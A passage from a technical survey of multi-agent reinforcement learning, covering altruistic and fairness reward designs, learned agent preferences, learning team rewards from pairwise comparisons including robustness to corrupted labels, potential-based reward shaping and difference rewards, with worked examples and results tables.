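The angle is 45° if an agent and its companions each earn 4, and 0° if the agent earns 4 and they earn nothing. An agent with a target of 0° is selfish, one with a target of 45° aims for an even split, and one with a target of 90° aims for the others to get everything. The weight *w* sets how much meeting the target matters compared with the agent's own reward *rᵢ*.

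The agents played two games in groups of five, and the researchers drew new groups from a population of 30 for every episode. Agents earned +1 for each apple they collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In HarvestPatch, a patch of apples never recovers once somebody picks the last one. In both games, each agent gains in the short run by letting others do the cleaning or hold back from picking, and selfish populations did badly.

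For each game, McKee and colleagues trained 12 uniform populations, in which every agent had the same target, and 80 mixed ones. Equality in the table runs from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all get the same amount.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
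| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

Uniform altruists collected the most apples in HarvestPatch but shared them very unequally. Some agents still had to eat the apples even though every agent wanted the others to have them, so a few specialised in eating while most did the work that benefited the group.

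The typical agent earned more reward in a mixed population than in a uniform one. Median reward was 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues read the higher median as a sign that the policies generalise better, because a typical agent could cope with varied companions and had not learned just one narrow role.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, because the mixed populations did best at an average of 75° and there was no uniform population at that average. At 45°, the only average both kinds share, the results were fairly close. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets helped slightly in HarvestPatch when the average was high, but the corresponding effect in Cleanup was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit may come from agents being mostly but not entirely altruistic.

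Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, went after the same inequality without mixing the agents at all. They built altruism and fairness into one reward. For two agents, with *s* standing for selfishness, it is:

*u = (s · r_self^ρ + (1 − s) · r_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

The exponent ρ controls fairness. If *s* = 0.5 and one agent earns 9 while the other earns 1, *u* is 5 at ρ = 1, where the formula is a plain average, and 4 at ρ = 0.5. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, *u* approaches 1, the smaller of the two rewards. An even split of 5 and 5 gives 5 at every ρ, so a lower ρ makes an unequal division less attractive. Wei and colleagues applied the formula to future rewards as a whole rather than at each moment, because agents in these games often earn apples at different times.

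The researchers tested fair-minded agents mostly in pairs. In a hard version of Cleanup, where half of all cleaning attempts fail, fair-minded agents shared the cleaning in nine of ten runs. In all ten runs with a common reward, one agent cleaned while the other ate. The fair-minded pairs earned a combined 0.31 per time step, compared with 0.18 for the common-reward pairs. They also did better in Harvest, a close relative of HarvestPatch, earning 0.72 against 0.58, though the researchers used only one random seed there.

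Rewarding agents for the well-being of others has drawbacks. Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, object that it makes credit assignment harder. Wei and colleagues agree that when others' rewards depend little on an agent's actions, they are just noise and slow its learning. The agents in Wei and colleagues' study also rarely punished free riders. When these agents were made extremely altruistic, equality collapsed, much as it did among the uniform altruists of McKee and colleagues.

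Wei and colleagues tried many values of *s* and ρ and kept those that worked, and McKee and colleagues chose *w* the same way, so none of these orientations represents what any person wants. The word "preference" comes from psychology, where it describes people, but here it refers to a setting that a designer adjusts until the group does well.

### Agents that choose their own preferences

*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets the agents adjust their own preferences. In its example, two driverless cars meet at a junction without signals. They may crash if both care mostly about speed, and they both wait if both care mostly about safety. The team does better when one leans towards speed and the other towards safety, and it doesn't much matter which car does which.

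In PCMA, each agent has several individual rewards, such as progress and safety, and a set of weights, called its "preference", that add up to 1. A small network, the planner, sets the weights based on what the agent can see. The agent learns from the team's reward plus a smaller contribution from its own weighted rewards. The planner learns from the team's reward and a bonus for making the agents differ, but not from the individual rewards.

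Wang and colleagues also analysed when differences help. After one small learning step of size η by each of *N* agents, the team's expected reward *J* rises by at least

*η · Σᵢ ‖∇ᵢJ‖² + η · N · (p̄ · b̄ + κ · D)*

apart from terms that become negligible as η shrinks. The first part is the direct effect of learning from the team's reward. In the second part, *p̄* is the agents' average preference, and *b̄* measures how much pursuing each individual reward helps the team on average. *D* measures how much the preferences differ, and κ measures how well those differences match what each agent can contribute. The result assumes that κ is positive. In other words, variety helps if each agent leans towards the thing that it, in particular, is well placed to do.

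A toy game in the paper's appendix shows what happens when individual preferences are not kept beside the team's reward. Two agents each choose a number. The team does best when the numbers are 1 apart and centred on zero, so the ideal pair is ½ and −½. Each agent also has two individual rewards, one pulling it towards +1 and the other towards −1.

| Preferences | Where the agents settle | Team's shortfall from the best |
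|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 leans towards +1 and agent 2 towards −1 | ½ and −½ | 0 |
| Both agents weigh the two pulls equally | ¼ and −¼ | 1/16 |
| The same leanings, swapped between the agents | 0 and 0 | 1/4 |

Swapping preferences between the agents preserves their variety, but the team then does worse than a team of identical agents. So the benefit here comes from how well each preference fits its agent.

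The toy game also suggests why Durugkar and colleagues found preferences useful in their experiments, when their theory showed only that preferences could be harmless. Agents that learned from the team's reward alone would also reach ½ and −½, but more slowly. With a step size of 0.1, they would close 10% of the remaining gap at each step, while agents with well-matched preferences would close 20%. A good preference can therefore get a team to the same solution sooner, which looks like a better result when training time is limited.

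In larger tests, Wang and colleagues compared PCMA with three standard methods that gave all the individual rewards equal weight. When two agents had to cover two landmarks, PCMA succeeded every time and the best standard method 80% of the time. When four drones had to catch a target, PCMA succeeded 94% of the time and the best standard method 87%. PCMA tied with the best standard method on one of three StarCraft combat maps. These figures are averages over only three training runs. In the landmark task, learned preferences also beat random ones and identical ones. Training became unstable when the individual rewards had half as much weight as the team's reward, so PCMA's agents must give their individual rewards much less weight than the predators did.

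*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) separates two levels of preference. The user sets a team preference, such as how much finishing the task matters compared with saving energy. Each agent then learns an individual preference over the same two goals, which Xia and Herrmann state is not a further requirement from the user.

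The method first estimates what each agent contributed to each goal by comparing the action the agent took with the others it might have taken, while keeping its teammates' actions the same. The agent's individual preference determines how the method combines those estimates in the next update. The agents then act again with their updated policies, and the method adjusts the individual preferences according to whether the update helped with the team preference.

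Learned preferences that change from moment to moment gave only a small benefit. Xia and Herrmann scored each method by how good a range of trade-offs it offered between task performance and energy use. On four simulated tasks, the version with these preferences scored 0.4% to 1.6% higher than a version without them, which is about as much as the scores varied between runs. Most of the gain seems to have come from the contribution estimates, since the version that had them but no learned preferences already beat the best of the more standard methods by 4% to 15%.

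Both of these methods adjust the preferences during training to improve the team's performance. That makes sense when the preferences are only a tool, but not when they are meant to represent what a person wants. Durugkar and colleagues fix each preferred policy before training starts, so it could in principle record someone's wishes. Preferences that the agents learn for themselves could not, unless the designer tied them to a user in some other way.

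Wang and colleagues used a simpler version of their method to control the speed of simulated cars at a four-way junction, with no other system to prevent collisions. Cars from the north or east started with a weight of 0.6 on efficiency and 0.4 on safety, and cars from the south or west had the reverse. The cars completed 69.6% of their journeys, only slightly more than the 68.6% for the same learning algorithm without preferences. When the researchers pushed the two groups' preferences further apart, collisions fell from 30.4% of cars to 23.3%, but the junction handled 1,192 cars an hour instead of 1,716. A car's preferences depended on the road it arrived by, so a passenger from the south who was late for work would still have been in one of the more cautious cars.

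## The case for learning the team's reward from comparisons

Demonstrating a preferred way of working takes someone who can do the job. More people can compare examples of teamwork, because those who can neither define good teamwork nor take part in it can often still recognise it. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of traffic lights at many junctions. Good coordination there means balancing throughput, fairness between junctions and passenger comfort, which is hard to express as a single number. A resident or a traffic engineer could still watch two recordings and pick the better one.

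### From judgements to a reward

The usual method has four steps:

1. Record the team at work and arrange the recordings in pairs.
2. Ask someone which recording in each pair is better.
3. Fit a reward function to the answers.
4. Train the agents on the fitted reward with an ordinary multi-agent learning algorithm.

Some versions repeat the cycle with new recordings as the agents improve.

The third step needs a model of how people answer. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a logistic formula from 1952. Write *R(τ)* for the total reward of a recording τ, added up over all its steps. The model gives the probability that a person prefers τ to another recording τ′:

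*P(τ preferred to τ′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(τ) − R(τ′)))*

If the totals are equal, the answer is a coin toss. If τ is ahead by 2, the person picks it 88% of the time, and if it is ahead by 3, 95% of the time. Fitting means choosing the reward function that makes the collected answers most probable, which is the same as minimising this loss:

*loss = average of −log P(chosen recording preferred to the other)*

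Suppose someone judges recordings of the route game by the common task reward (4 for "both L", 2 for "both R" and 1 for different routes). Out of 100 comparisons between "both L" and "both R", they pick "both L" 88 times. A model that gives the two outcomes equal rewards has a loss of 0.69. With a difference of 2 the loss falls to 0.37, and with a difference of 5 it rises again to 0.61, because the model then gives too low a probability to the 12 answers that went the other way. The best-fitting difference is ln(88/12), or 1.99. If the person also prefers "both L" to "different routes" 95 times out of 100, the best fit for that difference is ln(95/5), or 2.94. The true differences are 2 and 3, so 200 answers have almost recovered the reward.

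The comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, since adding 10 to every outcome's reward would fit the answers equally well. The size of the fitted differences also depends on how often the person is inconsistent. If all 100 answers had favoured "both L", the loss would have kept falling as the fitted difference grew, so no value would have been best.

Comparing whole recordings also doesn't show which moments were good. A model can assign the entire difference between two recordings to the last step and fit the answers just as well, but agents learn poorly from such a reward. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a penalty for sudden jumps in reward between neighbouring steps, while fitting a separate reward for each agent from that agent's own labels. The penalty helped in two of the paper's four simulated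 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also lower the reward for actions that the recorded agents would have been unlikely to take, and this second penalty mattered more than the first. When the recordings are fixed in advance, the fitted reward can be badly wrong about actions that don't appear in them, and agents will find those actions during training. The penalty raised the trained agents' score in the cooking game Overcooked from 0 to about 239.

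### Why a team makes this harder

Like a common reward, a judgement of the whole team provides little information about each member. Suppose a team's reward is the sum of its two agents' contributions, and comparisons show that one recording is better than another by 2. Each agent may have contributed 1 more in the better recording, or one may have contributed 3 more and the other 1 less.

People also find whole teams hard to judge. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of online battle games, where a judge has to assess attackers, defenders and supporters at once, although they do quite different jobs.

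Recordings in which only one agent behaves differently would separate the agents' contributions. The theory also requires such recordings.

### What the recordings must cover

Earlier work had shown that good data on the best policy is enough for a single agent. An algorithm can be pessimistic about everything else and still find a policy that is nearly as good. Zhang and colleagues proved that this kind of data is not enough for several agents looking for a Nash equilibrium.

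*U(π)* is how uncertain we remain, given a dataset, about the rewards and state changes that a joint policy π encounters, and π\* is an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of coverage. The last column counts the note combinations each level would involve for one step of the chord task, where four agents choose among 12 notes, if an algorithm can't generalise from one combination to another.

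| Coverage | What the data must cover | What must be small | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | The equilibrium | *U(π\*)* | 1 |
| Unilateral | The equilibrium and every change by one agent alone | Largest *U(πᵢ, π\*₋ᵢ)* over all agents *i* and policies *πᵢ* | 45 |
| Uniform | Every joint policy | Largest *U(π)* over all π | 20,736 |

Here *π\*₋ᵢ* stands for the equilibrium policies of all agents except *i*. Single-policy coverage is not enough, but unilateral coverage is, and it is far less demanding than covering everything.

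The proof that single-policy coverage is not enough uses two small games. In both, Player 1 chooses b₁ or b₂ and wants a high number, while Player 2 chooses a₁ or a₂ and wants a low one.

| Choices | In the data? | Number in game 1 | Number in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁, a₁ | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b₁, a₂ | No | 1 | 0 |
| b₂, a₁ | No | 0 | 1 |
| b₂, a₂ | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In game 1, b₁ is better for player 1 and a₁ is better for player 2, whatever the other player does, so the equilibrium is (b₁, a₁). In game 2, both preferences are reversed and the equilibrium is (b₂, a₂). The data includes both equilibria, but both recorded outcomes are worth 0.5 in both games. Each is therefore equally likely to be preferred when they are compared, and no amount of such comparison data can distinguish the games.

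The Nash gap is the sum of what each player could gain by changing only its own policy, so it is 0 at an equilibrium. If an algorithm outputs policies that play b₁ with probability *p* and a₁ with probability *q*, its Nash gap is 1 − (*p* + *q*)/2 in game 1 and (*p* + *q*)/2 in game 2. These gaps add up to 1, so any output has a gap of at least 0.5 in one of the games.

These players have opposite interests, unlike the members of a cooperative team. With a fully common reward, a designer can treat the whole team as one agent that chooses every action, so data on the best joint policy is enough in principle. The same difficulty arises when agents keep their own preferences. In the route game, recordings in which both agents take the same route never show what one of them would gain by switching alone, so a designer with only those recordings could not work out how large α must be.

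Unilateral coverage is awkward to use in practice because it refers to an equilibrium that nobody has found yet. The algorithm behind the theorem is also too slow to run. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues approximated the condition by recording teams of trained experts with one member replaced by a less skilled agent. They then trained new agents on different mixtures of recordings. The table gives the new agents' scores on two of the tasks, where higher is better. In the landmark task, each of two agents knows only where the other has to go.

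| Recordings | Overcooked | Landmark task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 3 | −29.0 |
| ¾ experts, ¼ random behaviour | 35 | −18.8 |
| ½ experts, ¼ experts with one weaker member, ¼ random | 222 | −18.8 |
| Equal parts of these three and all-novice teams | 239 | −18.9 |

In Overcooked, recordings of teams with one weaker member accounted for most of the effect. In the landmark task, any recordings of poor play were enough. The mixture of recordings barely mattered in a third task. In a fourth, which required precise movement, the share of expert recordings mattered more than variety.

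The training maximised the sum of the agents' fitted rewards, so these results are not a direct test of a theorem about agents with different aims. A simpler explanation is that a reward model learns from differences in performance. Experts all play well, so comparing them gives the model little to learn from. Recordings with one weaker member add differences that the model can trace to a particular agent. Both explanations support collecting comparisons that include teams in which one member does something different.

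### When some of the answers are wrong

The Bradley-Terry model allows for honest mistakes, but careless raters, software faults or an attacker can do more damage. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sees the whole dataset and changes a fraction ε of the samples in any way. Each sample consists of two recordings and one label for each agent.

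Their algorithms fit each agent's reward with a method that resists corrupted samples. They then calculate an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each joint policy and choose the policy with the smallest estimated Nash gap. For *n* agents and *m* samples, the true gap is at most of the order of:

- *n · ε + n/√m* under uniform coverage, where the dependence on ε is very slightly worse than linear;
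- *n · √ε + n/√m + n/√T* under unilateral coverage, where *T* is the number of optimisation steps.

These expressions leave out factors for the length of the recordings, the complexity of the game and the quality of the coverage. Some of these factors are large, and in the full theorem for uniform coverage, one grows exponentially with the length of the recordings.

Collecting more data shrinks the term with *m* but not the term with ε, so it cannot offset a fixed share of corrupted samples. Cleaning the data helps, though less when coverage is weak. Cutting corruption from 4% to 1% divides the ε term by about four under uniform coverage but only by two under unilateral coverage. Nika and colleagues note that the square-root dependence on ε matches what is known for a single agent, and that nobody has shown whether it can be improved.

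The guarantees assume that rewards and state changes are weighted sums of known features, that uncorrupted answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the attacker changes fewer than half of the samples, and that the data had the required coverage before the attack. Because each sample contains every agent's label, one user who misreported in every comparison would corrupt all the samples. This would exceed the limit on corrupted samples, and the guarantees would no longer apply.

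Evaluating every joint policy is also infeasible except in tiny games. Nika and colleagues therefore offer a faster algorithm that finds only a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the agents can coordinate through a shared random signal, and none gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. The error still grows with √ε.

### Three ways to handle credit

Three methods from 2026 differ in how much of the team each judgement covers. Mu and colleagues' MAGPIE gives every agent its own teacher. Dai and colleagues let evaluators judge an agent together with its neighbours in a network. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) train teams of language models with MAPL, in which each judgement covers the team's joint result.

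| | MAGPIE | Neighbourhood feedback | MAPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | Hand-written rules, one set per agent | Simulated evaluators | Scoring functions for each task |
| Tasks | Moving to landmarks, passing messages, running a phone production line | Reaching a goal on a grid (4 agents), catching prey (20 agents) | Summaries, coding, tool use, travel plans (2 agents) |
| Result | Close to training on the true reward | Close to the optimum on the grid, and better than both baselines | Much better than untrained teams, about level with one larger model |
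| Main cost | A teacher for every agent | Up to 500,000 answers per agent per update | Scores as well as comparisons |

Programs supplied the answers in all of these experiments, as they did in those of Zhang and colleagues. Simulated judges never get tired, apply the same standard every time and usually have access to the true reward. The results therefore show that a team can learn from comparisons when the answers are good, but not how well real users or experts would answer. The programs also judged how well the agents did the task, not how any particular person would have liked it done.

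In MAGPIE, each agent has its own teacher, which compares short recordings and judges only how well that agent did its job and worked with the others. The method fits one reward per agent with the Bradley-Terry model, adds the rewards and trains the whole team on the sum. This suits teams whose members do different jobs, and no teacher has to judge everything at once.

In the production-line task, three agents run the component mounting, assembly and testing stages of a phone factory. Each agent chooses a low, medium or high speed, and faster work uses more energy. If one stage runs too fast, phones pile up at the next. The assembly agent's teacher favours efficient work and finished phones, and penalises energy use and overflow at the assembly or testing stage. Agents trained on the teachers' comparisons did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Both took about 37.4 hours of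 computing time, even though learning from comparisons used 300 comparisons per agent in each round of feedback.

Each teacher's rule scores both recordings and prefers the one with the higher score. Someone therefore still had to write a numerical reward for each role, which is the work that comparisons are supposed to avoid. The experiment does show that little is lost when such a reward is learned from comparisons.

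MAGPIE also beat two methods that learn from judgements of the whole team. But whenever the individual teachers disagreed, Mu and colleagues gave those methods a random label to imitate an overloaded human judge. Real judges may do better than chance in such cases, so the size of MAGPIE's advantage is uncertain.

The theory behind MAGPIE assumes that a teacher prefers a change in its agent's behaviour exactly when the change raises the whole team's expected reward. In effect, this assumes that the teachers have already solved the credit problem. An expert on a production line might come close to judging changes this way, but a user with personal wishes would not. In the route game, a teacher who represents one user would violate the assumption by approving that user's agent's switch from L to R, although the switch hurts the team.

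Dai and colleagues train agents without a reward model. At each update, every agent adds a small random change to its policy. The team runs many times with the old policies and many times with the changed ones. For each agent, evaluators then compare pairs of recordings, one from each set of runs, that show only that agent and its neighbours. If 60% of evaluators prefer the changed version, inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives an estimated improvement of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and the agent moves its policy in the direction of its random change. If 40% prefer it, the estimate is −0.41 and the agent moves its policy in the opposite direction. Each agent draws its changes independently, so the effects of its neighbours' changes tend to cancel out over many updates.

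No central computer has to coordinate the learning, which would be useful for traffic lights or large groups of robots. But the method needs an enormous number of answers. The grid task used 500 pairs of recordings per update and 1,000 answers per pair for each agent, or two million answers per update for four agents. The task with 20 predators used 20,000 answers per agent per update. Dai and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on human preferences could supply the answers, which would be necessary at this scale. However, using such a model would bring back much of the reward modelling that their method leaves out.

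The number of answers needed per agent also rises steeply with the accuracy required. According to the paper's analysis, it grows roughly as 1/ε⁵, where ε is now the permitted error, so halving the error takes at least 32 times as many answers. Even then, the analysis guarantees only that the agents approach a stationary point, where no small change to their policies would noticeably help, though larger changes might.

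Letting evaluators see only neighbours adds a separate error. With the grid's discount factor of 0.9, the bound on this error shrinks by only 10% for each extra link of distance that the evaluators can see. The bound is probably pessimistic for tasks like this one, because the agents came close to the optimum when evaluators saw only immediate neighbours.

In MAPL, two small language models share a task. For example, one writes a helper function and the other writes the main program that uses it. The training compares their joint solution with one from another set of models and records which is better. One version fits a reward model to these comparisons, then applies reinforcement learning. Another skips the reward model and directly makes the preferred solutions more likely.

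With a reward model, MAPL has the team try the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the average in both models. MAPL doesn't try to work out which model deserves the credit. The table shows the best result, in percent, from each group of methods. Each single model is similar in size to the whole team.

| Task | Untrained team | Team, comparisons | Single model, comparisons | Single model, true score | Team, true score |
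|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 22.9 | 92.9 | 88.0 | 94.5 | 95.4 |
| Coding | 62.5 | 65.8 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 75.2 |
| Tool use | 25.5 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 56.3 | 53.4 |
| Travel plans | 66.9 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 74.5 | 84.3 |

Training on comparisons clearly taught the models to work together, but the case for using a team instead of a single model is weaker. Among systems trained on comparisons, the team beat the single model by about five points on summaries and by less than one on coding and travel plans, and it lost by about one on tool use. Liu and colleagues say that MAPL approaches the results of training on the true score. That is fair for one of the three algorithms they trained that way, but the best of the three scored nearly ten points higher than MAPL on coding.

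Further tests support the theory about coverage. With 80 comparisons in either case, teams generally did better when the researchers collected them in four rounds during training than when they collected them all beforehand. On coding, this raised the score of the version without a reward model from 23.0% to 58.5%. Teams often learned poorly from comparisons with stronger opponents. When the comparison solutions came from models four times as large, the summary score of the version with a reward model fell from 86.3 to 66.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to reproduce what larger ones do, so a comparison may favour behaviour the team cannot reproduce.

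MAPL also uses the true scores of solutions, which human judges would not normally provide. After each round, it keeps only the comparisons whose winning solutions have the highest scores, such as the best 4 out of 20. People who only say which of two solutions is better don't give these scores, so with real users the designer would need to ask more questions or find another way to choose which comparisons to keep.

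### An equilibrium of the learned game can still be poor

The theorems of Zhang and colleagues and of Nika and colleagues guarantee a small Nash gap, which does not ensure a good outcome even if the fitted rewards are perfect. In the route game with a common reward, "both R" and "both L" each have a gap of 0, so minimising the gap does not favour the better one.

MAGPIE's basic theorem has the same limitation. It describes a procedure that changes one agent's policy whenever that agent's teacher approves, and stops when no teacher approves any further change. If the team starts at "both R", a switch by either agent alone lowers the reward from 2 to 1, so both teachers object and the team stays at half the reward it could have had. The teachers would have to judge a change to both agents' policies at once for the team to leave "both R".

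The practical version of MAGPIE avoids this trap in principle, because it seeks the policies with the highest total reward. But adding up rewards fitted to different people creates another problem, because the Bradley-Terry model assigns larger reward differences to people who choose more consistently, as if they felt more strongly. Suppose two users want opposite things equally strongly, but one answers carefully and picks their favourite 95% of the time, while the other is distracted and does so 73% of the time. The fitted reward differences are about 3 and 1, so the sum gives the careful user's preference three times as much weight. A designer could rescale the rewards so that both have the same spread, but this would also erase the difference between a user who cares a great deal and one who hardly minds.

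## The case for building expert knowledge into the rewards

A team learns from a comparison which of two attempts was better, but not what would have been better than both. If both attempts failed, knowing which was better may be of little use. An expert can often help before the team has succeeded once. In RoboCup KeepAway, a simulated football game in which one side tries to keep the ball, a coach might tell the players to spread out and take different roles. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* turned both kinds of advice into rewards. Experts can also point out intermediate states that lead to success, such as a chopped onion beside an empty plate, and actions to rule out, such as pressing too hard on a patient's arm.

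### Hints that leave the goal alone

Rewarding each promising step is the obvious method, but it can backfire. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small example of the problem. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so a cyclist that goes back and forth forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

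Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The expert gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The agent then receives an extra reward for each move from *s* to *s′*:

*F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)*

Here γ is the discount factor. If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the cyclist gains 3 for going forward and loses 3 for going back. The total reward for the loop is −2, the same as without the hint.

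The general argument is short. Add up the discounted extra rewards along any path that starts in *s₀*:

*[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)*

Each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel, provided the potential is zero once the task has ended. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, the starting state's potential Φ(*s₀*), and the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward preserves the best policy in every environment.

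The expert doesn't need to know the solution. In one of Klassen's examples, an agent must collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. A designer who guesses that the whole trip takes 50 steps can set the potential at −25 after two flags and −15 after three, so picking up the third flag adds 10 to the reward. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, but even a rough estimate speeds up learning. Experts can also describe what each action requires and achieves, and let a planning program derive the potentials. Devlin and Kudenko's *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* extended this approach to teams.

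### The same hint given to several learners

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved the corresponding result for Markov games. When the other agents' policies are fixed, the hint changes an agent's total reward by −Φ(*s₀*) whatever that agent does. Its best response therefore stays the same, and so does the set of Nash equilibria. This holds however many agents receive hints.

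The test game has two agents and no discounting. Agent 1 first chooses between playing safe, which gives a reward of 9, and taking a risk. After the risky choice, the agents get 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. The helpful potentials are 5 at the start, 10 after the risky choice, 15 after a match and 0 everywhere else. When agent 1 takes the risk, each agent receives an extra 10 − 5 = 5. The table shows these extra rewards through the end of the game and compares them with plain bonuses of 10 for taking the risk and 30 for failing to match.

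| What the agents do | Task reward | Extra reward at each step | Total with potentials | Total with plain bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the risk and match | 10 | +5, +5, −15 | 5 | 20 |
| Take the risk and fail to match | −10 | +5, −10, 0 | −15 | 30 |
| Play safe | 9 | −5, 0, 0 | 4 | 9 |

The potentials lower every total by 5 and leave the order unchanged, whereas the plain bonuses make failure the best outcome. Agents with the plain bonuses learned to fail. Agents without any hint reached the best equilibrium 72% of the time, and those with the helpful potentials reached it every time. Devlin and Kudenko also tried misleading potentials, which gave the 15 to the failed match. Those agents always settled on playing safe, rather than on failing or on the best equilibrium.

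A hint can change which existing equilibrium the agents reach, but it can't create a new one. Giving an agent potentials has the same effect as using those numbers as its initial estimates of how good each state is. A lone learner will eventually correct bad estimates. In a team, one agent's bad estimates also change what the others experience, so the group may settle on a different equilibrium before anyone corrects them. The misleading hint did little harm in this game because playing safe earns a reward of 9 instead of 10, but the theorem doesn't limit how large the loss can be.

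The theorem also limits what an expert can express through potentials. Suppose a safety engineer gives a potential of −10 to the state where the care robot presses too hard on the patient's arm. Without discounting, the robot loses 10 when it starts pressing too hard and gets 10 back when it stops, so the potential doesn't make pressing less attractive overall. Potentials can help a team learn to reach a goal already in the reward. To add something the reward leaves out, such as pain or a user's taste, the designer has to change the goal with a lasting penalty or block the action.

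Many engineers give up the guarantee anyway. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct bonuses.

### Paying agents for what they contribute

Hints about promising states don't solve the problem of credit assignment. Difference rewards address it by paying each agent what the team would have lost without it:

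*Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)*

Agent *i*'s reward, *Dᵢ* = *G(z)* − *G(z₋ᵢ)*, is the team's reward minus what the team would have received without agent *i*'s contribution. At any given step, *G(z₋ᵢ)* doesn't depend on what agent *i* does, so an action that raises *Dᵢ* raises the team's reward by the same amount. Subtracting *G(z₋ᵢ)* also removes much of the noise from the other agents.

Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a beach with five sections and 100 visitors. A section with *x* visitors is worth *x · e^(−x/7)*, which is highest at seven visitors. The seventh visitor raises a section's value from 2.546 to 2.575 and so earns 0.029. An eighth would lower it to 2.551 and earn −0.024. With a common reward, each agent would have to detect these changes in a total of about 10 while 99 others were also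 moving. (The best total puts seven visitors on each of four sections and crowds the other 72 onto the fifth, which would be hard on the 72 if they were people.)

Expert knowledge goes on top as a potential, so that each agent receives

*G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)*

In the beach test, the potential assigned each agent to a section by its number. Agents with this combined reward settled 23.8 times faster than agents with difference rewards alone. The speedup is large, but the potential nearly specified the solution. In a second test, the potential was closer to what a real expert might know. Four agents had to spread out over a grid to observe points of interest, and the potential only encouraged them to leave the centre. On the larger of two grids, agents with the combined reward performed 196% better than agents with difference rewards alone. Difference rewards were a weak baseline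 there, since agents rewarded only for their own observations did better, but the combined reward also beat agents given both that individual reward and the same potential.

A poor hint, a potential that attracted visitors to slightly overcrowded sections, also worsened final results here with both the common reward and difference rewards. But difference rewards limited the damage, and agents that combined them with this hint finished about as well as agents that combined the common reward with its best hint.

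The combined method preserves the equilibria of the game with difference rewards, which may not be those of the original game. For designers who need to preserve the original equilibria, Devlin and colleagues suggest using *G(z₋ᵢ)* as the potential, which requires no expert. Both methods require calculating how the team would have done without each agent. When the reward function is unknown, *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to estimate that function.

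### Advice while the team is learning

Experts can't foresee every mistake, so it makes sense to let them watch the team and comment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, built a system for this. Its main test is a version of Overcooked in which three chefs have to prepare and deliver a salad. Training pauses at most five times, and each time:

1. A person watches a recording and comments in ordinary language, for example that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion.
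2. A language model, GPT-4o, works out which agent each comment concerns.
3. The model picks a reward template and fills it in. The red chef might lose reward in proportion to its distance from the onion.
4. The new reward joins the agent's earlier ones, whose weights shrink. If the team then does better on the original task, the new reward gains weight, and if not, it loses weight.

The table shows results for a three-ingredient salad in a kitchen that a counter divides in two.

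| Training | Average return |
|---|---|
| No advice | 27.4 |
| Advice once, at the start | 43.1 |
| Repeated advice, without sorting the comments by agent | 45.3 |
| Repeated advice, sorted, without adjusting the weights | 68.7 |
| Full M3HF | 102.7 |
| No advice, bonus for picking up or chopping any ingredient | 94.9 |

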